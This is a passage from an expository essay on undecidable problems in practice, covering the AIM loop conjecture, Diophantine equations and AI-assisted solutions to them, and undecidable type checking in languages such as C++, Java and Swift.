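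The centre of a loop consists of the elements that commute and associate with every element. If we treat elements as equal when they differ only by a factor from the centre, we get a simpler loop with its own centre. The loop's nilpotency class is the number of times we must do this to reach a loop with a single element. A group is an AIM loop exactly when its class is at most 2. Loop theorists long believed the same of all loops, until Piroska Csörgő found an AIM loop of class 3 with 128 elements.

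Michael Kinyon noticed that every known example of this kind becomes a group after one such simplification, and a commutative group if we ignore factors from a somewhat larger set, the nucleus. The AIM conjecture states that this is true of all AIM loops. *Loops with abelian inner mapping groups* (Kinyon, Veroff and Vojtěchovský, 2015) shows that the conjecture, which seems to be about whole structures, amounts to seven equations. One of them is a(K(x, y), z, u) = 1, where a(x, y, z) is the factor by which (xy)z differs from x(yz), and K(x, y) is the factor by which xy differs from yx.

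Prover9 cannot prove these equations directly, so Robert Veroff guides its choice of clauses. He first looks for a proof with an extra assumption that makes the problem easier. Prover9 then searches without this assumption, giving priority to clauses that match steps of the earlier proof. One of his programs also restarts Prover9 with a different ordering of expressions whenever it gets stuck, and carries over the promising clauses. Some proofs took more than 50 restarts. For loops that satisfy x(x(yz)) = (x(xy))z, the proofs of the seven equations have between 2,191 and 2,842 steps. Kinyon and his co-authors doubted that turning them into human proofs was worth the effort.

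Prover9 showed that, for AIM loops in general, four of the seven equations are equivalent to each other, and so are the other three, so it is enough to prove one from each group. At a conference in June 2023, Kinyon presented a proof in *The Weak AIM Conjecture* that every AIM loop has class at most 3. The full conjecture would imply this limit, but no limit on the class was known before.

The proof combines results from Prover9 with a human argument that could not be expressed as an equation in Prover9. Changing a loop's multiplication in a certain way produces a related loop called an isotope. Isotopes of AIM loops are also AIM loops, so whatever Prover9 proves about all AIM loops also holds for their isotopes. If all isotopes of a loop are commutative, the loop is a commutative group. In the crucial case, Prover9 therefore only had to prove that a simplified loop is commutative, and the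 human argument then implied that it is a commutative group.

The full conjecture was still open in June 2025, when *AIM Project* (2025) listed about twenty special cases, several of them only half proved. Kinyon suspects it is false, possibly because of an infinite commutative counterexample. If the counterexample is infinite, neither Prover9 nor a finite model finder would settle the conjecture.

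### Do provers only work for equations?

One could object that these successes all come from one area of mathematics, and recent results of the same kind support the objection. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) repeats part of the Equational Theories Project for associative operations, again with Vampire's proofs translated into Lean. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (2026) presents a tool that shortens provers' proofs, and tests it on 1,431 implications from the project. Tao had asked for a readable replacement for one of Vampire's proofs, but another prover had produced only a 137-step proof.

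Equational problems suit these provers because they can be stated completely in a few short lines. A typical theorem in number theory or geometry depends on hundreds of definitions and earlier results, and each gives the prover more clauses to combine. The Robbins search showed that selecting clauses is hard even with three equations. Many proofs also need induction, which first-order logic can express only as an infinite list of axioms.

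More problems can be stated as equations than it first appears, however. The AIM conjecture did not seem to be about equations until someone found the right formulation, and the same is true of the search for trivializations of group presentations. Automated reasoning can also settle questions that have nothing to do with algebraic laws. The deciders of Blanchard and colleagues settled millions of halting questions, though these programs were designed only for that purpose.

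In 2026, language models also began to settle open problems in other fields. In February, Harvey reported in *Axiom.AI Just Solved a Math Problem No Human Could Crack* that AxiomProver had proved Fel's conjecture in Lean. In July, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had used the company's model Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebraic geometry. Neither result came from a prover like Vampire or Prover9, so the objection still describes those programs fairly well.

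## Solving Diophantine equations one at a time

Vampire and Prover9 have achieved little in number theory, which has an undecidable problem of its own. A Diophantine equation sets a polynomial with integer coefficients equal to zero, and the solutions must be integers. In 1900, in the tenth problem on his list, David Hilbert asked for a procedure that determines "in a finite number of operations" whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution (quoted in Koymans and Pagano, 2026, *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*).

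No algorithm can determine, for every Diophantine equation, whether it has an integer solution. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson developed much of the proof, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed it in 1970.

### How an equation can imitate a program

Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich proved more than Hilbert's question required. A polynomial equation can contain a parameter a as well as its unknowns. For example, a = (x + 2)(y + 2) has a solution in natural numbers x and y exactly when a is composite. Their theorem states that for every set of natural numbers that a program can list, there is a polynomial equation with parameter a that has a solution exactly when a belongs to the set. Since a program can list the programs that halt, some equation has a solution exactly when program number a halts. An algorithm that decides whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution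 would therefore solve the halting problem.

Such an equation has to describe a program's whole run with a fixed number of unknowns, although the run may have any length. In outline, the construction goes like this:

1. Write the run as a list of numbers, and pack the list into the digits of one large number, just as 3, 1, 4 becomes 314.
2. Express the program's rules as conditions on these digits. In binary, it is enough to be able to say that an addition produces no carry. Adding a and b produces no carry exactly when the number of ways to choose a things out of a + b is odd. For instance, 5 + 2 (101 + 10 in binary) has no carry, and there are 21 ways to choose five things out of seven.
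3. Express these numbers of choices with powers such as 2<sup>n</sup>, where n is itself an unknown.
4. Replace the powers with polynomials. This was the missing step, and it needed a polynomial equation whose solutions grow exponentially. The equation x<sup>2</sup> − 2y<sup>2</sup> = 1 suggests that this is possible, since its solutions (3, 2), (17, 12), (99, 70), ... grow by a factor of almost six each time. Matiyasevich used the Fibonacci numbers, which also grow exponentially.

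Two conditions P = 0 and Q = 0 can then be combined into the single equation P<sup>2</sup> + Q<sup>2</sup> = 0.

If the theorem was true, all Diophantine problems would reduce to equations with a fixed number of unknowns and a fixed degree. This had seemed so unlikely that it counted as an argument against the theorem. Bayer, David and colleagues (2025), in *Diophantine Equations over ℤ*, quote an early review by the logician Georg Kreisel, who found such a reduction "not altogether plausible". James Jones later showed that degree 4 and 58 unknowns are enough if the unknowns are natural numbers. For integers, Bayer and colleagues proved that the problem is undecidable for equations with at most 11 unknowns and a degree of at most about 1.7 × 10<sup>63</sup>. Their first publication gave wrong degrees, and they became confident of the numbers only after checking the calculation in the proof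 assistant Isabelle. Zhi-Wei Sun has since reduced the number of unknowns to ten.

Most equations that number theorists study one by one have two or three unknowns and a small degree. The theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm that solves all of these.

Undecidability extends to larger number systems. A number field consists of the fractions, finitely many added numbers such as √2, and everything that addition, multiplication and division produce from them. Its ring of integers plays the role of the whole numbers. For √2, this ring contains the numbers a + b√2 with integers a and b. Allowing such solutions changes the problem, since x<sup>2</sup> = 2 now has one. Koymans and Pagano proved in *Hilbert's tenth problem via additive combinatorics* (December 2024) that, for any of these rings, no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in it. Their result also covers every other infinite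 ring that finitely many elements generate by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Mathematicians had known this only for certain number fields. The fractions do not form such a ring, and Poonen lists as open whether an algorithm can recognise the equations with rational solutions.

### Equations that an algorithm can decide

Algorithms exist for several classes of equations:

- **One unknown.** An integer solution must divide the constant term, so there are only finitely many candidates. (If the constant term is 0, then 0 is a solution.)
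- **Linear equations.** The equation 6x + 10y = 15 has no solution because the left side is always even. In general, a linear equation has a solution exactly when the greatest common divisor of the coefficients divides the constant.
- **Quadratic equations**, with any number of unknowns.
- **Cubic equations with two unknowns.**
- **Thue equations**, such as x<sup>3</sup> − 2y<sup>3</sup> = 1. The left side is a polynomial in x and y that cannot be factored, all its terms have the same degree of at least 3, and the right side is a fixed number.

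Nobody has found an algorithm for solving cubic equations with three or more unknowns, or proved that there is none (Grechuk and Ratcliffe, 2026, *On the shortest open cubic equations*). For equations outside the decidable classes, mathematicians usually have a computer search for a solution. If it finds none, they try to prove that no solution exists.

### Proving that an equation has no solution

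The simplest reason for an equation to have no integer solution is a congruence. The equation 2xyz + 1 = 0 has no solution because its left side is odd. More generally, one can replace all numbers with their remainders modulo some m and try the finitely many combinations. If none works, the equation has no integer solution, and m is a certificate for this.

Some equations have solutions modulo every m but none in integers. In x<sup>2</sup>y + 2y + 1 = 0, for example, y equals −1/(x<sup>2</sup> + 2), which always lies strictly between −1 and 0. A harder case is

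y(x<sup>2</sup> − y) = z<sup>2</sup> + 1,

which appears in Epoch AI's *Solve the finiteness problem for all equations of size H ≤ 24*. By an old theorem, every positive divisor of a square plus one leaves remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 4. Both factors on the left must be positive, because their product is positive and they cannot both be negative. So each leaves remainder 1 or 2. They cannot both leave 2, or z<sup>2</sup> + 1 would be divisible by 4, which it never is. Their sum is x<sup>2</sup>, which therefore leaves remainder 2 or 3. But squares leave only 0 or 1, so there is no solution.

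Descent shows that any solution would lead to a smaller one. Suppose x<sup>3</sup> + 2y<sup>3</sup> + 4z<sup>3</sup> = 0. Then x is even, say x = 2u. Substituting this and dividing by 2 gives y<sup>3</sup> + 2z<sup>3</sup> + 4u<sup>3</sup> = 0, which is the same equation with y, z and u in place of x, y and z. So y is even too, and by the same argument so is z. Halving all three numbers gives another solution, and we could repeat this forever unless all three were 0. The same principle lets us prove that a loop terminates, using a ranking function. More elaborate forms of descent apply to elliptic curves, such as y<sup>2</sup> = x<sup>3</sup> − 3.

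Other methods limit the size of the solutions. Axel Thue proved in 1909 that equations like x<sup>3</sup> − 2y<sup>3</sup> = 1 have only finitely many solutions, but his proof gives no bound on their size. Alan Baker found one in the 1960s. If θ is the cube root of 2, every solution satisfies x − yθ = ±(θ − 1)<sup>n</sup> for some whole number n. A solution with a large n would make a certain sum of logarithms, with integer coefficients about as large as n, exponentially small but not zero. Baker proved that such a sum cannot be much smaller than 1/n<sup>C</sup>, where C is a computable constant. An exponentially small number eventually falls below this, so n cannot be too large. The resulting bound is usually enormous, but further calculations reduce it until a computer can check the remaining cases. For this equation, the only solutions are (1, 0) and (−1, −1).

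For other equations with two unknowns, much depends on the genus of the curve that the equation describes, a whole number that measures the curve's complexity. It is 0 for a circle, 1 for an elliptic curve, and 3 for y<sup>3</sup> − y = x<sup>4</sup> + 2x − 2. In 1929, Carl Ludwig Siegel proved that a curve of genus 1 or more contains only finitely many points with integer coordinates, but his proof doesn't show how to find them. Baker and John Coates gave a method for genus 1 in 1970. For genus 2 or more, Gerd Faltings proved that even the points with rational coordinates are finitely many. A method for listing all of these would settle the equation, since one could then check which have integer coordinates, but no general method is known.

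### Sums of three cubes

The equation x<sup>3</sup> + y<sup>3</sup> + z<sup>3</sup> = k shows how large the smallest solution of a short equation can be. It has no integer solutions if k leaves remainder 4 or 5 when divided by 9. Every integer has the form 3q or 3q ± 1, and since (3q ± 1)<sup>3</sup> = 27q<sup>3</sup> ± 27q<sup>2</sup> + 9q ± 1, its cube is a multiple of 9 plus −1, 0 or 1. The sum of three cubes is therefore a multiple of 9 plus a number between −3 and 3, which rules out remainders 4 and 5. Roger Heath-Brown conjectured in 1992 that there are infinitely many solutions for every other k.

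In early 2019, 33 was the smallest number without a known solution or an obstacle of this kind. Earlier searches had covered all k below 1,000 at once, with x, y and z up to 10<sup>15</sup>. Booker (2019), in *Cracking the problem with 33*, used a method that is faster for a single k. Let z be the smallest of the three numbers in absolute value, and let d = x + y. Since

x<sup>3</sup> + y<sup>3</sup> = (x + y)(x<sup>2</sup> − xy + y<sup>2</sup>),

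d must divide k − z<sup>3</sup>. The search then has three steps:

1. Choose a value of d.
2. Find the remainders that z can have modulo d. These are the cube roots of k modulo d, and there are usually few of them.
3. For each z with such a remainder, calculate (4(k − z<sup>3</sup>)/d − d<sup>2</sup>)/3. This number equals (x − y)<sup>2</sup>, so it must be a perfect square. If it is, x + y and x − y give x and y.

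For k = 79, which the solver qfn2l found to be a sum of three cubes, d = 2 is enough, and z must be odd. When the search reaches z = −19, it calculates (79 + 6,859)/2 = 3,469 and then (4 × 3,469 − 4)/3 = 4,624, which is 68<sup>2</sup>. So x + y = 2 and x − y = 68, which gives x = 35 and y = −33.

Trying all pairs of numbers up to a limit B would take about B<sup>2</sup> steps. Booker's method takes only slightly more than B, according to *Power values of power sums* (2023). It found

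33 = 8,866,128,975,287,528<sup>3</sup> − 8,778,405,442,862,239<sup>3</sup> − 2,736,111,468,807,040<sup>3</sup>

after about three weeks on a computer cluster, or roughly 15 years of processor time. That left 42 as the only unsolved case below 100. Booker and Sutherland (2020), in *On a question of Mordell*, improved the method and ran it on Charity Engine, a network of 500,000 volunteers' computers. After more than a million hours of processor time, they had

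42 = 80,435,758,145,817,515<sup>3</sup> + 12,602,123,297,335,631<sup>3</sup> − 80,538,738,812,075,974<sup>3</sup>.

They also solved 165, 579 and 906, which left seven unsolved cases below 1,000: 114, 390, 627, 633, 732, 921 and 975. The case of 114 was still open in October 2026. In *Representing integers as a sum of three cubes*, Grantham and Walsh (2022) proposed another way to choose d and started searching for solutions to unsolved cases.

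The failed searches are weak evidence that the remaining numbers have no solution. Heath-Brown estimated that the number of solutions up to B grows only like the logarithm of B, so finding the next one can take a search many times as long. For k = 3, which has the easy solutions (1, 1, 1) and (4, 4, −5), Booker and Sutherland found another with much larger numbers. Nobody knows whether k = 3 has infinitely many solutions.

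### Equations in order of size

In 2018, a MathOverflow user called Zidane asked what the smallest unsolved Diophantine equation is. To make the question exact, he defined the size of an equation. To compute it, one moves everything to one side, replaces every variable with 2 and every coefficient with its absolute value, and adds up the terms. For example, x<sup>2</sup>y + 2y + 1 = 0 has size 8 + 4 + 1 = 13. Only finitely many equations have a given size, apart from renaming variables, so one can try to solve them all in order of size.

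Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, began doing this in 2021. Grechuk (2021), in *Diophantine equations*, reported in a version of April 2022 that he could determine whether a solution exists for every equation of size below 31. Grechuk and Go (2026), in *Certifying non-existence of integer points on curves*, recount how the smallest unsolved equation has changed since August 2021:

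| Size | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | y<sup>2</sup> − xyz + z<sup>2</sup> = x<sup>3</sup> − 5 | No solution, proved by Majumdar and Sury |
| 29 | x(x<sup>2</sup> + y<sup>2</sup> + 1) = z<sup>3</sup> − z + 1 | Booker found (4280795, 4360815, 5427173) |
| 31 | y<sup>2</sup> − x<sup>3</sup>y + z<sup>3</sup> + 3 = 0 | No solution, proved by Denis Shatrov in 2024 |
| 32 | y<sup>3</sup> − y = x<sup>4</sup> + 2x − 2, and three others | No solution, proved by Grechuk and Go in 2026 |

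The smallest equations still open at the end of October 2026 have size 34:

- 6 + x<sup>3</sup> − y<sup>2</sup> + y<sup>2</sup>z<sup>2</sup> = 0
- 2 + x<sup>3</sup> + xy + y<sup>2</sup> + y<sup>2</sup>z<sup>2</sup> = 0
- 6 + x<sup>3</sup> + xy<sup>2</sup>z + z<sup>2</sup> = 0

Like Antihydra, they are short questions that no known general theory answers.

When a search finds no solutions, a rough estimate of how many to expect can suggest what to do next. For 7x<sup>3</sup> + 2y<sup>3</sup> = 3z<sup>2</sup> + 1, the number of solutions up to B should grow like a power of B, unless there are none. A search that finds nothing is therefore strong evidence that no solutions exist, and Grechuk and Ratcliffe eventually proved this. For y<sup>2</sup> + 7xyz + 3x<sup>3</sup> = 2, the number should grow only like the logarithm of B. Small searches also found nothing, but a larger one found a solution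 in 2024.

The equations of size 32 were harder because they have two unknowns and genus 3. Only finitely many solutions are expected, so an equation might have none by chance, with no simple obstruction to find. These equations were on a list of 30 such equations open since 2021. Grechuk and Go write that there was every reason to think they could not be solved until someone found an algorithmic version of Faltings's theorem.

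Their solution for 25 of the 30 needed nothing so deep. It uses the theorem about divisors of a square plus one, and similar theorems for expressions such as u<sup>2</sup> + 2v<sup>2</sup>. A related equation that had also been open is the shortest example:

2y<sup>3</sup> + xy + x<sup>4</sup> + 1 = 0.

Checking remainders modulo 4 shows that x is odd and y leaves remainder 2, and y must also be negative. Rewriting the equation as (−y)(2y<sup>2</sup> + x) = (x<sup>2</sup>)<sup>2</sup> + 1 shows that 2y<sup>2</sup> + x is a positive odd divisor of a square plus one. So it leaves remainder 1, and since 2y<sup>2</sup> is divisible by 4, x leaves remainder 1 as well. But the equation also implies

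(x − y)(2y<sup>2</sup> + 2xy + 2x<sup>2</sup> + x) = (x(x + 1))<sup>2</sup> + 1.

Here x − y is positive and odd, so it too should leave remainder 1. But it leaves remainder 3, because 1 − 2 = −1. This contradiction proves that there is no solution.

Anyone can check the second identity by multiplying out. The hard part is finding x − y, and for the equations of size 32 Grechuk and Go had a computer search for suitable expressions. The other five equations on the list needed far larger certificates and cubic reciprocity, which concerns remainders of cubes. One proof uses 20 auxiliary polynomials and 58 relations between them. All these proofs are formalised in Lean.

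### Solutions found with AI systems

Grechuk (2024), in *A systematic approach to Diophantine equations*, keeps a list of open problems, which he has updated ten times. It covers several questions besides whether a solution exists, such as whether there are infinitely many. The original version contained 205 equations:

| Date | Solved | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 12 April 2024 | 0 | 205 |
| 26 December 2024 | 17 | 188 |
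| 23 January 2026 | 21 | 184 |
| 1 April 2026 | 31 | 174 |
| 13 July 2026 | 69 | 136 |
| 30 August 2026 | 78 | 127 |
| 1 October 2026 | 124 | 81 |
| 30 October 2026 | 145 | 60 |

Grechuk counts a few of the equations as solved because he decided to accept a known description of their solutions. Mathematicians, including Ashleigh Ratcliffe, also solved some without AI. But for the 67 equations solved in September and October 2026, Grechuk credits nearly every result to someone working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Eugene Go used GPT-6 Astra to prove that the 30 equations with two unknowns have no solutions.

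Some of the AI-assisted results are single large solutions. In May 2026, Grechuk and Ratcliffe had named y<sup>2</sup>z + yz<sup>2</sup> = x<sup>3</sup> + x<sup>2</sup> + 3x − 1 as the smallest open cubic equation. By 1 October, Avi Eisenberg had used Claude to find a solution:

x = 16,852,584,801,875, y = 20,167,801,990,609, z = −28,496,089,784,237.

Others are formulas that produce infinitely many solutions. For z<sup>2</sup> + y<sup>2</sup>z + 2x<sup>3</sup> + 1 = 0, Jamal Agbanwa and ChatGPT 5.6 found polynomials in r that give a solution for every odd r. For example, r = 1 gives (1, −2, −1) and r = 3 gives (−1159, 18, 55639). Anyone can check results of both kinds by substituting the numbers or formulas into the equation. Some of the proofs that no solution exists are harder to check. Two of Eisenberg's proofs with Claude relied on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture,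 until Go removed that assumption.

One group of equations has been harder to solve than the rest. Grechuk proposed nine equations of size at most 24 to the research organisation Epoch AI as a test for AI systems. The task is to prove that each has infinitely many solutions. To make answers easy to check, Epoch AI's *Finiteness Problem for Diophantine Equations* requires three solutions to each equation in which x has more than 50 digits, which no brute-force search could find. GPT-5.2 Pro failed, even on an easier warm-up equation. Grechuk was about 99% confident that solving all nine would require a powerful new method. ChatGPT 5.4 Pro solved three of them by March 2026, but the other six were still open at the end of October. The smallest is z<sup>2</sup> + y<sup>2</sup>z + x<sup>3</sup> − 2 = 0, of size 22.

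## Programming languages whose type checking is undecidable

Type checking is undecidable in several popular languages, and their compilers do it before translating any of the program. A type describes what kind of value an expression can have, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list of dates. The type checker, usually part of the compiler, checks whether the program uses every value as its type allows. For example, it rejects a program that tries to divide a piece of text by 3.

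Type checking is easy when types are fixed names. But most modern languages have generic types, such as "list of T", where T can be any type, including another list. The checker must decide whether two long type expressions mean the same thing, or whether one is a special case of the other. If the rules for comparing types can simulate any Turing machine, no algorithm can answer every such question. Unlike number theorists, language designers can change the problem when it turns out to be undecidable, and some have done so.

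### Computing with C++ templates

A C++ template is a pattern from which the compiler generates code for particular types or numbers. This one counts how many steps the Collatz rule takes to get from n to 1:

```
template<unsigned long long n>
struct Steps {
    static const int value = 1 + Steps<(n % 2 == 0) ? n/2 : 3*n + 1>::value;
};

template<>
struct Steps<1> {
    static const int value = 0;
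};

int a[Steps<7>::value];
```

The last line declares an array. An array's length is part of its type, so the compiler must calculate the number of steps from 7 before it can check any code that uses the array. The first definition leads from 7 to 22, then to 11, and eventually to 1, where the second definition supplies the value 0. This takes 16 steps, so the array has 16 cells.

The numbers in this example have a fixed number of bits, but templates can also nest types to any depth, and a nested type can serve as the tape of a Turing machine. *Java Generics are Turing Complete* (Grigore, 2016) cites a 2003 report by Todd Veldhuizen for the result that type checking in C++ is undecidable. C++ programmers use templates to write programs that run during compilation, with help from libraries such as Boost.Hana.

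### Subtyping as a Turing machine

Java has no such templates, but its compiler has to decide whether one type is a subtype of another, meaning that values of the first can be used wherever the second is expected. Integers, for example, are a subtype of numbers. But a printer of numbers is a subtype of a printer of integers, because it can print any integer. To compare two types of printer, the compiler therefore compares the types they print in the opposite order. Java programmers request this behaviour, called contravariance, by writing "? super" in a type.

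Grigore proved that these swaps are enough to simulate any Turing machine. In his construction almost every class has one type parameter, so we can leave out the brackets and write L N Z for L<N<Z>>. Suppose the program declares that, for every type x, Q x inherits from L N Q L N x. The compiler then handles a question like this:

1. Is Q E E Z a subtype of L N L N L N E E Z?
2. By the declaration, Q E E Z inherits from L N Q L N E E Z. Both types now start with L. Removing it and swapping the sides gives a new question: is N L N L N E E Z a subtype of N Q L N E E Z?
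3. Removing N and swapping again gives: is Q L N E E Z a subtype of L N L N E E Z?

One pair "L N" has moved from the right type to the left type. If we read the left type backwards and then the right type forwards, we get a tape with the head, Q, in the middle. The head has moved one cell. Other declarations make the head write a different letter, change its state, or turn around at the end markers E. The first type is a subtype of the second exactly when the simulated machine halts.

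In Grigore's first example, the head moves to one end of the tape and back, which leads back to the original question, so the comparison never ends. He also translated into Java a machine that checks whether the ZF axioms of set theory are consistent.

Nobody is likely to write such code by accident. For a small pattern-recognition task, Grigore's automatic translation produced more than a gigabyte of Java, too much for the compiler to handle in reasonable time. A machine designed by hand reduced the code to a few megabytes, and the compiler took minutes to process inputs of up to ten letters. Because of the theorem, a Java type checker can be proved to give only correct answers, but not to give an answer for every program. If a running program had to compare types in the same way, an attacker might supply types that make it hang.

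Pierce had shown in 1991 that subtyping is also undecidable with bounded quantification, which lets a programmer write a function for every type X that is a subtype of some T. The question had reopened after someone found a case in which the standard checking procedure runs forever. Pierce started from machines with two counters, which can imitate any Turing machine, and translated each into a statement about subtypes that is provable exactly when the machine halts. To compare two types of the form "for every subtype X of T, ...", the checker compares the bounds with the sides swapped and then compares the rest, with X now bounded by a new type. The bounds can therefore store data, and each comparison can carry out a step of the machine.

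### Inferring types that the programmer left out

Many languages let programmers omit types and have the compiler infer them. System F is a small theoretical language in which functions can be generic and take other generic functions as arguments. J. B. Wells proved in the 1990s that no algorithm can decide whether a System F program without type annotations has a valid type.

*The Undecidability of System F Typability and Type Checking for Reductionists* (Dudenhefner, 2021) outlines Wells's proof, which has two steps. The proof starts from semi-unification, which was already known to be undecidable. An instance of this problem is a list of pairs of expressions with unknowns. A solution gives each unknown the same value in all pairs. Further substitutions, which may differ from pair to pair, must then be able to turn the left side of each pair into the right side. This resembles type inference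 because a generic function has one general type, and each use of it needs a special case of that type. Wells first reduces semi-unification to checking whether an unannotated program has a given type. He then reduces that question to whether a program has any type at all, by constructing programs that force their variables to have chosen types.

Language designers avoid this problem by requiring some annotations. If the programmer writes out all the types in a System F program, checking them is easy. Haskell and OCaml build on a compromise called Hindley–Milner, which infers all types as long as functions don't take generic functions as arguments. Inference takes exponential time in the worst case, but ordinary programs rarely come near it. Haskell programmers can still write a function that takes a generic function as an argument if they state the argument's type.

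### Depth limits and syntactic conditions

Most compilers for languages with undecidable type checking stop after a while. GCC, a widely used C++ compiler, limits nested template instantiations to a depth of 900 by default. The Collatz rule takes 949 steps to get from 63,728,127 to 1, so GCC rejects the template above for this number, although the calculation would soon finish. Programmers can raise the limit with a compiler option.

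Rust's compiler has limits on recursion, described in its source code as "arbitrary", and a program can include a line that changes them. When TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, reaches a limit, it reports that a type is "excessively deep and possibly infinite". "Possibly" is accurate because reaching a limit doesn't show that the computation would never end. With a limit, type checking always finishes, but whether a program is valid may depend on the compiler and its settings.

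Haskell's main compiler uses conditions that guarantee termination in advance. A Haskell programmer can declare, for instance, that lists can be compared if their elements can. To determine whether lists of lists of integers can be compared, the compiler checks whether lists of integers can be, and then whether integers can be. By default, it accepts such a declaration only if each new check involves smaller types than the last, as measured by the number of symbols in them. This size is then a ranking function, so the search must end.

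These conditions also exclude harmless declarations. For example, a programmer might declare that every type whose values can be converted to text can also be displayed on a web page. To check whether a type can be displayed, the compiler would then have to check whether it can be converted to text. The second question is no smaller than the first, so the compiler rejects the declaration, even though the search would still end if converting values to text never depended on displaying them. The UndecidableInstances option switches off the conditions, and the compiler then relies on a depth limit to stop searches that go too deep.

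C# and Scala restrict inheritance instead. According to Grigore, the restriction allows exactly the programs in which his simulated tapes have bounded length, and halting is decidable for these. His construction therefore can't be used to show that type checking is undecidable in either language, though Scala's is still undecidable for other reasons.

### Swift's generic constraints

In Swift, a language developed at Apple, the undecidable part of type checking is a word problem. A Swift protocol lists what a type must provide, which can include other types, called associated types. For example, every type T that meets the protocol Sequence has an element type, T.Element, and a type for its parts, T.SubSequence. The protocol requires a sequence and its parts to have the same element type, so T.Element, T.SubSequence.Element, T.SubSequence.SubSequence.Element and so on are infinitely many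 names for one type. If a function needs two values of the same type, the compiler has to recognise when two of these names refer to the same type.

Pestov (2020), in *Swift type checking is undecidable*, pointed out that such names are words and that a protocol can impose any finite list of equations on them. His simplest example has one letter:

```
protocol Z5 {
    associatedtype A : Z5 where A.A.A.A.A == Self
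}
```

If T meets this protocol, so does T.A, and therefore T.A.A exists too. The condition makes T.A.A.A.A.A the same type as T, which leaves five different types. With more associated types, the equations can describe any monoid with finitely many generators and relations. A monoid is like a group, except that its elements need not have inverses. Pestov wrote a protocol for a monoid whose word problem is known to be undecidable. It has five letters and seven equations:

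ac = ca, ad = da, bc = cb, bd = db, ce = eca, de = edb, cca = ccae

No compiler can correctly decide every question about which types are equal under this protocol. Pestov thought this explained why Swift's developers had struggled with a series of crashes and incorrectly compiled programs. They kept fixing individual cases and finding more, because the compiler was supposed to accept every protocol and had no method that could work for all of them.

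Pestov's *The "Requirement Machine", a new generics implementation based on term rewriting* describes the replacement. The compiler now runs Knuth–Bendix completion on the equations, with limits on the number of rules and their length, and it rejects a protocol that exceeds them. For the seven equations above, the compiler reports the error "rule length limit exceeded". *Type Checking with Rewriting Rules* (2024) formalises the technique and discusses its use in another language, Hylo.

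Completion also fails for some protocols whose word problem is decidable. Pestov's simplest example has two associated types, X and Y, and the equation XYX = XY. Completion produces XYX → XY, XYYX → XYY, XYYYX → XYYY and so on forever. Yet the comparison is easy: whenever an X comes after X and one or more Y's, delete it. As with the equation aba = bab, an abbreviation helps. If the programmer adds a third associated type W that equals XY, three rules are enough:

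XY → W, WX → W, WY → WW

The Swift compiler then accepts the protocol. The Rust compiler also rejected the first version and accepted the second when Pestov tried them. The older Swift compiler had accepted the first version, but although it recognised that XYYYX equals XYYY, it failed to recognise the same equation with one more Y.

Pestov expects that truly undecidable protocols will never arise in practice. He knew of one real project, the database library RealmSwift, where completion failed because two protocols with endless chains of associated types applied to the same type. RealmSwift's developers could fix this by declaring that the chain eventually repeats, as they had intended it to.

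Other users have run into the limits. Swift's bug report *SR 16024* describes code with a long chain of nested collection types, and the remedy was to raise the limit on the length of names. A forum post, *Requirement Machine Failure?*, describes code that compiled with Swift 5.7 but not with 5.8. The user could not tell from the error message which part of the code was responsible. These anecdotes don't show what share of ordinary programs reaches a limit.

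Swift programmers are more familiar with another error, which appears when the compiler cannot check an expression "in reasonable time". This error comes from a decidable problem. Swift has many versions of operators such as + for different types, so the compiler may have to try a huge number of combinations to check an expression with several operators. According to *Roadmap for improving the type checker*, the compiler gives up on an expression after trying a million choices or using 512 megabytes of memory.

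Better heuristics have made Swift's type checking much faster, although it still takes exponential time in the worst case. One expression that Swift 6.2 could not check took 4 milliseconds after the developers improved the order in which the compiler tries the choices. The total checking time for one large project fell from 42 seconds in Swift 6.1 to 10 seconds with the changes they were preparing for later versions.

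### Languages that require termination

The proof assistants Lean and Rocq are also programming languages, in which a theorem is a type and a proof is a program of that type. They normally require every function to terminate. Otherwise, a programmer could prove that 0 = 1 by writing a function whose return type is 0 = 1 and whose body only calls the function itself.

Termination also matters for type checking, because types can contain calculations. A list of length 2 + 2 and a list of length 4 have the same type, which the checker confirms by doing the addition. The calculations can be much longer, as when Rocq runs the deciders to check the five-state busy beaver proof.

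The compiler accepts a function without further proof if every recursive call receives a smaller part of the original argument, such as a list without its first element. Euclid's method doesn't have this form, so in Lean it may look like this:

```
def gcd (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if h : b = 0 then a else gcd b (a % b)
termination_by b
decreasing_by exact Nat.mod_lt _ (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero h)
```

The second-to-last line names b as the ranking function, and the last line proves that the remainder a % b is smaller than b. Lean can find some simple proofs of this kind automatically, but for a complicated function the programmer may have to spend more effort proving termination than writing the function.

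Nobody can use this method to define a function that counts Collatz steps, because nobody has proved that such a function terminates. A programmer can add an argument that limits the number of steps, and the function then returns either the count or a message that the limit was too low. Lean also accepts the function without a proof if the programmer marks it "partial". It runs normally, but the programmer can't prove anything useful about its results.

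A language in which every function terminates also has a theoretical limitation: it cannot contain its own interpreter. If it did, a programmer could use the diagonal argument to write a function in the language that differs from every function in the language, which is impossible.

Type checking can be undecidable even in a language that requires programs to terminate. Mario Carneiro showed that it is undecidable whether two types are equal under Lean's rules. Lean's checker therefore misses some equalities, which the programmer then has to prove explicitly.

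## Why the instances people meet are mostly solvable

No algorithm decides halting, termination or the equality of Swift types in general, yet tools settle most of the instances they receive. Four explanations are plausible. When people write a program or pose a problem, they may already have a reason to expect a particular answer, one that a short certificate can express. The instances may be small. People may rewrite or avoid instances that tools fail on. The same structure may also recur so often that a few techniques cover most cases.

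### Simple reasons and small programs

In an editorial for Communications of the ACM, Moshe Vardi suspected that most real programs terminate for simple reasons. In *Loop Patterns in C Programs*, Pani, Veith and Zuleger (2015) measured how many loops are especially easy to prove terminating because every pass moves a variable in the same direction and compares it with a bound that the loop never changes. One such loop runs while i < N, adds either 2 or 3 to i, and then subtracts 1. They also ran Loopus, a stronger tool that tries to calculate an upper limit on the number of passes.

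| Collection of C programs | Loops | Simplest kind of proof | Loopus found a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
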